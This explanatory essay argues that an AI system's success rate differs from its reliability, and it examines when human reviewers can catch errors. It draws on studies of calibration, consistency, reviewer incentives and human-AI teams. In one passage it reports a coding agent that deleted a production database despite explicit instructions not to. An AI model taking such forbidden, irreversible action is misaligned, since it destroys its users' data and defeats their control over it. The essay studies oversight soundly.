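# AI reliability that helps people oversee AI, and reliability that lets AI act alone

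## What success rate, reliability and oversight mean

AI systems that run on large language models answer questions, write documents and software, and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. Some work as assistants, where a person reads their output and decides what to do with it. Others work as agents, whose output takes effect before anybody has looked at it. Developers and researchers mostly compare these systems by the share of tasks they get right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe this as standard practice in testing agents, and object that this single number hides the behaviour that matters most once a system is in use.

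Suppose a law office tests two assistants on 1,000 questions about its contracts, and each gets 800 right. Assistant A fails all 200 questions that involve counting days to a deadline. Assistant B also makes 200 errors, but they can occur on any kind of question. It sometimes gets a deadline or a party's name wrong, and occasionally cites a clause that doesn't exist. Both have a success rate of 80%, but because that is an average over all the questions, you can't tell from it which ones each assistant got wrong.

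Suppose the office has a paralegal with time to check 200 answers. With A, the paralegal checks the deadline questions and finds all 200 errors, assuming a check always catches an error. With B, the paralegal has no reason to check one answer rather than another. Checking 200 at random finds about 40 errors, and the other 160 go out to clients. To catch all of B's errors, the paralegal has to check all 1,000 answers, so B saves the office very little work. Rabanser and colleagues likewise say that an organisation can divide work between people and agents when the agents' failures stay within a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when the failures are unpredictable.

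A better success rate does not remove the difficulty. If B improved to 98%, random checking would find one error in every fifty checks instead of one in every five. B would make far fewer errors, but each would take ten times as much checking to find.

People learn where a system fails when its errors follow a pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) recruited online workers to play a game in which objects travel down an assembly line and a simulated AI system called Marvin recommends whether to mark each one defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a button that returned the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and the button earned nothing. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so a good score depended on learning the error boundary, the line between the inputs a system gets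 right and the inputs it gets wrong. If a system is right 80% of the time and its errors follow no pattern, accepting every recommendation earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round, the same as never using the system. A worker who knows exactly which fifth of the recommendations to override earns an average of 3.2 cents a round.

When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted a simple rule, the share of workers making the best choice rose with practice. One worker first learned to override small red circles, kept losing money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that Marvin erred on small circles of any colour. When Marvin erred both inside the rule (85% of the time) and outside it (15% of the time), the share making the best choice stayed close to 50% however long people played. More complicated rules also lowered scores. The workers probably did better than people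 would in a law office, because they had a button that always returned the right answer and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. Each condition also had only 25 workers.

The pattern of failures need not be one that a person would have guessed. Current systems fail at some things people find easy and succeed at some things people find hard, which researchers call the "jagged frontier". In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid a reward. The average bid fell from 27 cents with one failure to 24 with three and 21 with five. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, it made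 no significant difference whether the failures fell on easy or hard diagrams (23 and 25 cents respectively). They suggest, but have not yet tested, that people can see a pattern of failures clearly even when it doesn't match their expectations, and that both groups saw a pattern of about equal clarity. They give the example of calculators, which are very unlike people but which people rely on without hesitation because they know what calculators are for.

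### The terms

*Success rate*, or accuracy, is the share of tasks or questions that an AI system gets right. *Reliability* is how steadily, predictably and safely the system behaves, measured separately from how often it succeeds. In everyday speech, "a reliable assistant" usually just means one that is right a lot, so measures of reliability have to separate out the success rate. When Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs of a task, they divide the observed variation by the largest variation possible at that success rate. A weak agent can therefore score higher on steadiness than a strong one. Reliability also covers how severe failures are. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to leave it alone. In a success rate, that would count as one failed task, the same as a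 badly formatted table.

Any system that is right less than 100% of the time needs a measure of reliability separate from its success rate, because two such systems can have the same score and still differ in how steady and predictable they are, as A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that a capable enough system needs no separate measure. They accept it for a system that is always right, since that system is also perfectly steady and predictable.

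*Oversight* means that a person judges an AI's output or action and can accept, correct or stop it. For high-risk settings, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it more strictly as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and to intervene when judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a head scan is overseeing in this sense, and so is a safety officer who checks a month of such reports for gradual changes in quality. Overseers need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that people without that control are given responsibility for harm they cannot prevent.

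According to the European Commission's page on *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The Future of Privacy Forum reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that a recent amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and to August 2028 for another.

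Putting a person into a process does not by itself produce oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person whose contribution is a necessary step in every decision from one who watches the process from outside and can step in, and it uses "human oversight" only for the second. The wider sense of the term covers both, since either person may catch an error. But a clerk who has to approve every output can end up approving all of them, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that routine approval provides no oversight. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output when a check would have revealed the error.

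*Autonomy* means that an AI's output takes effect without a person reviewing it first. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their main claim is that developers choose the level, and that a more capable model does not require a higher one. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent's model and tools stay the same at each level. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and the user does the research. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research, and asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its references are sound. A simple program that runs calculations all day in the background has more autonomy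 than a very capable agent that must ask before every action.

That choice changes how much a given failure matters. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an inconsistent suggestion is an annoyance when a person reviews and edits output before it takes effect, but in an unattended system it takes effect unchecked. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

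*Verification cost* is the time and effort a person needs to establish whether an output is right. Language models have made plausible text easy to produce but have done much less to make it easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this argument about scientific papers. Some parts of a check take a quick skim, while others require following the argument's internal logic. The author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to be sure of it has to reconstruct it, so a small saving per reader adds up. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers found a mathematical counterexample with the help of language models. The verification stage alone took 21 prompts and about twelve and a half hours of model response time. The paper's main lesson is that AI help mostly moved the human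 effort from generating arguments to verifying them, which needs its own expertise.

### Four properties and one test

Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Four properties of an AI system bear mainly on detectability:

- Expressed uncertainty is the confidence a system states in an answer, which is useful to the extent that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and matches how often the system is right.
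- Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that one does not know, instead of guessing.
- A checkable citation points to a source that a reader can open and that settles whether the claim has support.
- Legible reasoning is an account of how the system reached an answer that a person can follow and test.

Products tend to improve in several ways at once. A new model that cites its sources better is usually also right more often, so comparing it with the old one doesn't show which change helped. The test for each property is therefore to hold the success rate fixed, improve only that property, and count the errors that remain both with and without human review.

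In symbols, let N be the number of questions, p the share the AI answers correctly, and a the share on which it abstains. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of the wrong answers, and wrongly overrides a share s of the right ones (people do this, and Gaube and colleagues list it among the ways oversight can backfire). Then:

Errors with nobody reviewing = N × (1 − p − a)

Errors with a reviewer = N × [(1 − p − a) × (1 − c) + p × s]

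When the AI abstains on a question, the task counts as undone rather than as an error, and somebody still has to deal with it. For the law office, p is 0.8 and a is zero, so both assistants leave 200 errors when nobody reviews their work. If a careful paralegal makes 200 checks and introduces no new errors, c is 1 for Assistant A and 0.2 for Assistant B, which leaves zero errors with A and 160 with B.

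In the formulas, a citation or a stated confidence doesn't change p or a, so on its own it can only help through the reviewer, by raising c or lowering s. Such aids can also make review worse. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for people checking AI answers against a source document, and found that AI-written explanations made checking faster but also made people rely on the answers more and miss more of the wrong ones. Because c can fall even as checking gets faster, the test counts remaining errors instead of minutes saved.

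The line between helping a reviewer and replacing one is less firm than the formulas make it appear, because knowing where a system fails can help people check its answers and can also help them stop checking. For example, an operator can set a rule that withholds every answer below a certain stated confidence. The system then abstains on those questions, which reduces errors without human review. Similarly, the law office could keep the deadline questions for the paralegal and let Assistant A handle the other 800 alone, without a single error.

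### Why the distinction matters

Companies use the same models for assistants and agents, so when a developer improves a model, both uses benefit. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling out the model to subscribers of its ChatGPT assistant, and that it carries out multi-step tasks directly in software. OpenAI offers it in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model of that name as available on the company's developer platform, where customers can build whatever they like on it, and in Claude Code, its coding agent.

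Some people would rather see AI assist than act alone. Feng and colleagues cite researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and others oppose autonomy only for particular jobs or for the time being. People with these views have a reason to care which improvements developers work on and customers pay for. If the AI abstains as often as before, a higher success rate always means fewer errors when nobody reviews its work. With a reviewer the gain is smaller, and there is none if the reviewer was already catching every error. Each such improvement leaves the reviewer less to add, which weakens the case for paying one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that developers who aim only for accuracy implicitly assume the system will work on its own. An improvement that raises c without changing p makes the reviewer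 more valuable, at least until somebody turns that improvement into a rule that runs without a reviewer.

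## When it pays a person to check an AI's answer

The number of errors that remain after review doesn't reflect the effort the review took. A paralegal who checks all 1,000 answers catches every error but may have redone the whole job. Bansal and colleagues put errors and effort on one scale in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, so a reader can work out when a check is worth making.

In their model, a person receives an AI's answer and its stated confidence. The person can accept the answer, which takes no time or effort, or ignore it and do the task alone, which takes time and effort valued at λ. Checking an answer therefore means redoing the task, which is the kind of check that takes the most effort. A right final answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses β, which is at least 1. A person working alone is right with probability a. (In this section, a no longer means the share of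 questions on which the AI abstains.)

Let h be the probability that the AI's answer is right. The average payoffs are:

Accepting = h − (1 − h) × β = h × (1 + β) − β

Doing the task alone = a − (1 − a) × β − λ = a × (1 + β) − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when:

h ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

Replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth 1 + β, because the person gains 1 and avoids losing β. Doing the task, which takes effort λ, breaks even if it raises the chance of being right by λ/(1 + β). If the person is always right (a = 1), the task takes half a unit of effort (λ = 0.5) and an error loses one unit (β = 1), the confidence threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. At 75% confidence, accepting the AI's answer yields 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, the same as doing the task.

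The threshold rises when errors do more harm or checking takes less effort, so a reviewer should check more in both cases. People do seem to respond this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies of overreliance in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

### Three systems and one reviewer

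Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions. System A gets 80 right and reports 80% confidence in every answer. System B also gets 80 right, but marks 30 answers as doubtful, which include 18 of its 20 errors. System C gets 86 right but doesn't indicate which answers might be wrong. Assume the reviewer knows these figures and never makes a mistake.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
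| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 80 | 86 |
| Errors left after 30 checks | 14 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Average payoff under the threshold rule (λ = 0.5, β = 1) | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| The same if errors cost more (λ = 0.5, β = 3) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| The same if checks cost less (λ = 0.1, β = 1) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A reviewer who has to make 30 checks can only pick A's and C's answers at random, which finds 6 of A's 20 errors and about 4 of C's 14. With B, the reviewer can check the doubtful answers and find 18 of its 20 errors.

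A reviewer who follows the threshold rule wouldn't check A or C at all. Each of A's answers has a 20% chance of being wrong, and correcting an error is worth 2, so a check gains 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 deducted for checking. Accepting everything earns an average of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 with A and 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 with C. With B, only 12 of the 30 doubtful answers are right, so checking one gains 1.2 on average. Redoing those 30 earns 15 in total, after the deduction. Of the other 70 answers, 68 are right and 2 are wrong, so accepting them earns 66. The average across all 100 answers is 0.81.

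B serves this reviewer best, even though it is less accurate than C. A system that gave no signal about which answers were likely to be wrong would have to be right 90.5% of the time to match B's payoff, and about 97% of the time to leave only two errors after 30 random checks. A gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check.

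The last two rows of the table show how much the results depend on the loss from an error and the effort of a check. When an error loses three units, the threshold rises to 0.875. The reviewer then ignores A and C and does all 100 tasks, so C's extra accuracy doesn't help, while B still saves most of the work. When a check takes only 0.1 units, it makes sense for the reviewer to check every answer from A and C, and B's advantage nearly disappears. A developer can therefore help a reviewer either by showing where the errors probably are or by making each answer easier to check.

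*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) makes a similar comparison with real models. Ahuja ran six kinds of document work from regulated finance on four AI models, first with plain instructions and then with instructions to cite a passage, state a confidence for each item, and decline when the document didn't support an answer. The second version was slightly less accurate (94.8% against 96.2%). Ahuja calculates that to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items, a person would have to review all of the plain output but only 49% of the other. The figure for the plain output is too high, because checking about three quarters of it at random would bring the average error rate down to 1%. The stated confidence was also a weak guide, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is worthless and 1 is perfect. The 1% limit held in 17 of 20 cases. Even so, using the stated confidence reduced the reviewing by more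 than the slightly lower accuracy added to it.

### Training an AI for its reviewer

Bansal and colleagues tried to produce systems like B on purpose. Standard training rewards a model for doing well on every case. But under the threshold rule, the AI's accuracy only matters on the cases where its confidence passes the threshold, since the person redoes the others. It could therefore be worthwhile for a model to get worse on the cases it is unsure about if that made it more accurate on the rest or confident more often.

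They trained classifiers, here programs that sort cases into two groups, to maximise the team's payoff with a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and compared them with classifiers trained in the standard way. They used two synthetic datasets and four real ones: two on credit risk, one on reoffending, and one (MIMIC) on deaths in hospital. They used a linear model and a small neural network for each dataset, which gave 12 comparisons, each averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

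The team's expected payoff rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but its realised payoff fell in 9, including all 8 on real data. Accuracy fell in 11. For the linear model on MIMIC, expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while realised payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765 and accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%.

The two measures can diverge because they score accepted answers differently. Realised payoff is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Expected payoff, as the paper defines it, depends on the probability the AI gave the true answer, so a right answer held with 80% confidence scores 0.6 and a wrong one scores −0.6. A model can raise its expected payoff by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, which doesn't increase the team's realised payoff.

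The measure also undervalues a moderately confident AI. System A would score 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, less than the 0.50 a person earns alone, although accepting all of A's answers earns 0.60. Something similar happened on FICO, one of the credit datasets. The retrained model learned never to be confident, so the simulated person had to do every case. The linear model's expected payoff rose from 0.487 to 0.500, but its realised payoff fell from 0.575 to 0.500.

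Bansal and colleagues describe the gap as a mismatch between the training objective and the final measure. To rule out a poor search as the cause, they made simplified versions of the datasets with two features each and searched exhaustively through linear classifiers. The gap remained. When they searched directly for the highest realised payoff, they found classifiers that beat the standard ones by 0.034 and 0.068 on the synthetic data. On the real data the largest gain was 0.007, and two of the four datasets showed small losses on new cases, which they attributed to overfitting.

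The experiments support the claim that the most accurate model need not be the best teammate. On a synthetic dataset built to illustrate the idea, the linear model's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points while realised payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. But the experiments don't provide a training method that reliably makes better teammates from real data. They also involved no people, only a simulated reviewer that always followed the threshold rule. Bansal and colleagues warn that following this rule in real settings can be dangerous, because a person who accepts every confident answer may not notice when the AI starts failing in a new way.

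### Whether reviewers follow the rule

A reviewer who follows the rule redoes a task only when they are more likely than the AI to be right, so the team should never be less accurate than the AI alone. The team can be less accurate than the person working alone, because the reviewer may accept a slightly worse answer from the AI to save effort.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Where the people were better, the combination did 0.46 better than the people alone.

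In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, adding people made the AI's results worse on one task and better on another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

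Showing people the AI's confidence also made no significant difference on average. This counts against assuming that any confidence display will help, but it doesn't show whether System B would help, because the average covers displays of very different quality.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23, by themselves, showed no overall gain or loss against the better of the person or the AI working alone. But the shortfall has appeared again with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two,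 or 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers' checks of the agents' work were small.

A large fact-checking experiment shows in more detail where reviewers go wrong. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 Americans to each judge 30 statements as true or false, and paid them for accuracy. Each statement came with a link to a web search and a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading AI system at the time. Participants were told the probability was calibrated, so the set-up was close to the one in the theoretical model.

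Participants' behavior partly matched the model's assumptions. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. But when the AI was more than about 70% confident that a statement was true or false, they would have done better to copy it. Overall they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always copying the AI, because overriding it when it was confident offset their gains on the doubtful statements.

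The main cause was that participants were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how much weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1 points.

In a second round with 2,000 new participants, the researchers used a program that accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence met a threshold and passed the remaining statements to people. This raised accuracy to 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people judged every statement themselves and could see the AI's probability. Showing people the probability for the statements passed to them made no significant difference. The AI's confidence was useful for deciding which statements needed a person, but added very little to that person's judgment. The researchers estimate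 that with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the program would still pass 13.9% of statements to people, but that this would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%.

Seeing an AI's prediction can make a person's judgment worse when the AI is uncertain. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

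The threshold model doesn't account for that loss, because it assumes the reviewer discards a doubtful answer and works as if it had never appeared. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, and they also treated its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this double-counting can make it better to withhold a weak AI's advice. In the radiology experiment, the best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction. This suggests that it may sometimes be better for a system like B to flag a doubtful case without showing the AI's answer.

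### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

The model also assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case. B's advantage depends heavily on this, because B sends the reviewer the questions that are hard for the AI. If the reviewer also finds them hard and gets only 80% right, 6 of the 30 redone answers are wrong, and B's average payoff falls from 0.81 to 0.69, below C's 0.72. With the model's other numbers unchanged, B is the better choice only if the reviewer gets more than 85% of these questions right.

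Whether people meet that standard depends on the task. In the fact-checking experiment, the statements the AI was confident about were only slightly easier for people than the rest, but people were right on just 62% of the statements where the AI was at 50%. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which people and AI systems made systematically different errors, so groups containing both were more accurate than groups of either alone. When errors differ in this way, a question an AI is unsure about may be easy for the person who gets it.

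Reviewers also miss errors in work they do check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking an agent that operates a computer missed small but consequential errors when the display listed the agent's steps at length. This problem can grow as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, and cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. In the model, a better AI can lower a and raise λ. Both changes lower the threshold, so a reviewer who follows the rule will accept more answers without checking.

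When an agent carries out a long task, the reviewer also has to decide which steps to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models this choice by counting only time, including time spent redoing work after an error. Time is a poor measure of the harm from an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, and the paper suggests exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. The threshold formula gives a similar result. With a = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 99.95% for an error that causes a loss of 1,000 units, and a reviewer would need a very large record of comparable cases before trusting any stated confidence that high.

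## Higher success rates and more consistent behaviour

A higher success rate reduces errors whether or not anyone reviews the work. If the success rate of the law office's Assistant B improves from 80% to 90%, the errors that reach clients fall from 200 to 100 without review, and from 160 to 80 if a paralegal checks 200 answers at random. The figure of 80 assumes that the paralegal checks as carefully as before, but they may become less careful when nine in ten checks find no error.

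The success rate is also a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose success rates without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason through several steps. τ-bench ("tau-bench") simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team used only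 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. The team divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

*Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where the developer allowed that. If p is the share of runs of one task that succeed, then:

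Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p). The consistency score divides this by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail result can have, and subtracts the answer from 1. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website where the team posts its results, explains that this formula replaced a faulty calculation in an early version of the paper.

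Averaging the measure over tasks distinguishes between agents with the same overall success rate. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. Using five runs makes scores slightly too high, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

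*Robustness* is how well an agent maintains its success rate when conditions change. The team reworded the instructions, made 20% of calls to outside tools fail, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. The score is the success rate under the change divided by the normal rate, so an agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. Most agents handled failed tools and new formats well. They varied much more with reworded instructions, even though a rewording such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription" leaves the task unchanged.

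*Predictability* is whether an agent's confidence indicates how well it does. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration, the match between confidence and the actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent completes successfully, generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it stagnated, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Those models got better at estimating their overall success rate but not at identifying which tasks they fail.

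*Safety* here means only how often an agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm results. Another AI model judged this from records of the agents' work. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The team left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

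### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton, the latest additions, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were all noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of solving a task.

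The consistency result is more striking than it first appears, because higher accuracy alone should have raised the scores somewhat. An agent with a 95% success rate can't score below 0.81 on outcome consistency. An agent can also score well by failing every time. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker's leaderboard succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

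The overall score is less useful for judging whether an agent helps a reviewer. Its predictability component combines calibration and discrimination, and an agent can do well on it through calibration alone. System A from the previous section, which reported 80% confidence in every answer and was right 80% of the time, would score 0.84 on predictability. That equals the best score on the leaderboard, although its confidence was useless for choosing what to check. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 80.0%, scores only 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A reviewer who used its confidence to choose which tasks to check would do little better than choosing at random.

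The team tested agents on only two benchmarks, which is a narrow base for a claim about agents in general, and ran each model with only one set of supporting software per benchmark. They acknowledge that other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. The finding about discrimination depends less on the choice of measures than the overall trend does, because it doesn't rely on a combined score.

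### Why consistency matters most when nobody reviews

An inconsistent agent makes no more errors on average than a consistent one with the same success rate, but an operator can do less to prevent them. Suppose a company tests an agent five times on each kind of refund request before letting it run alone. A consistent agent will fail the tests for the kinds it can't handle, so the company can leave those to its staff. An agent that handles one kind correctly 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five tests, and it will then get one in ten of those requests wrong when it runs alone.

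A reviewer can reject a bad result and run the agent again. If the two agents that each succeed 60% of the time get five attempts at a task, the inconsistent agent produces at least one right result 99% of the time, so a reviewer who recognises a right result will almost always get one. The consistent agent produces one on only 60% of tasks, because it fails the other 40% on every attempt. If the agents work unattended and the same task comes up five times, the inconsistent agent gets all five right only 8% of the time, compared with 60% for the consistent one.

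Inconsistency can therefore help a reviewer if checking takes little effort. When it takes a lot, the reviewer is better off with a consistent agent, whose errors are easier to locate, as with Assistant A's deadline questions. Inconsistency has no such benefit in an unattended system.

Robustness also matters more without a reviewer, because a change in conditions can cause many errors at once. If an airline changes the date format in its database, an agent that depends on the old format could get every booking wrong. A reviewer approving the bookings would probably notice within the first few, but without one the errors would continue until customers complained.

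Rabanser and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability may be enough for an assistant, while reliability is a precondition for automation. They say human review allowed AI coding assistants to come into wide use despite being unreliable. Companies seem to supervise their agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

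The team argues that reliability needs its own measure even as models become more capable, because agents remain far from perfect on realistic tasks. It also expects researchers to keep designing harder tests as models improve. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability would stop being a concern for high-stakes autonomous work at somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, or between 100 errors and one error per 100,000 tasks. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

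They concede that they could be wrong. A straight line through their early results would have reached full reliability in three years, but they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The objection is stronger for work where errors do little harm. A shop could probably tolerate mistakes in 1% of its product descriptions without knowing in advance which ones were wrong.

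### Whether reviewers relax as the AI improves

The claim that an assistant needs only moderate reliability assumes that a reviewer will keep catching its errors. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people who rely too much on automated aids miss problems the aids fail to flag and follow advice that is wrong. Qi and Wang also cite a 2023 study in which incorrect AI output led radiologists away from diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

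A reviewer may also have a sensible reason to check less carefully. Suppose a company pays a bonus for every correct answer, and a careful check always catches any error but takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $2.50 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 2% it has to be $25, and at 0.2% it has to be $250. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, though it might grow more slowly under some schemes than in this example.

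Their solution is to plant errors. If the company plants a mistake in 5% of the answers and pays $10 for each one the reviewer corrects, the reviewer earns an average of 50 cents per check, however accurate the AI is. Reviewers must not be able to tell the planted errors from real ones, which may be hard to arrange. The model also leaves out other reasons to check carefully, such as professional pride or fear of being sued.

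A company could also choose an AI whose weaknesses are easier to predict, like Assistant A's. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises research by Bastani and Cachon, recommends this to make oversight cost less.

In the best-known experiment on the subject, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 applications for a software job. They judged only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested this ability, so every decision had a known right answer. Some recruiters had no AI help. Others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and were told which. The first 12 applications were for practice. The results below cover the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check,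 and adjust for differences between recruiters.

| AI help | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| AI right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| AI almost always right | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed its advice more often. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better AI making them careless.

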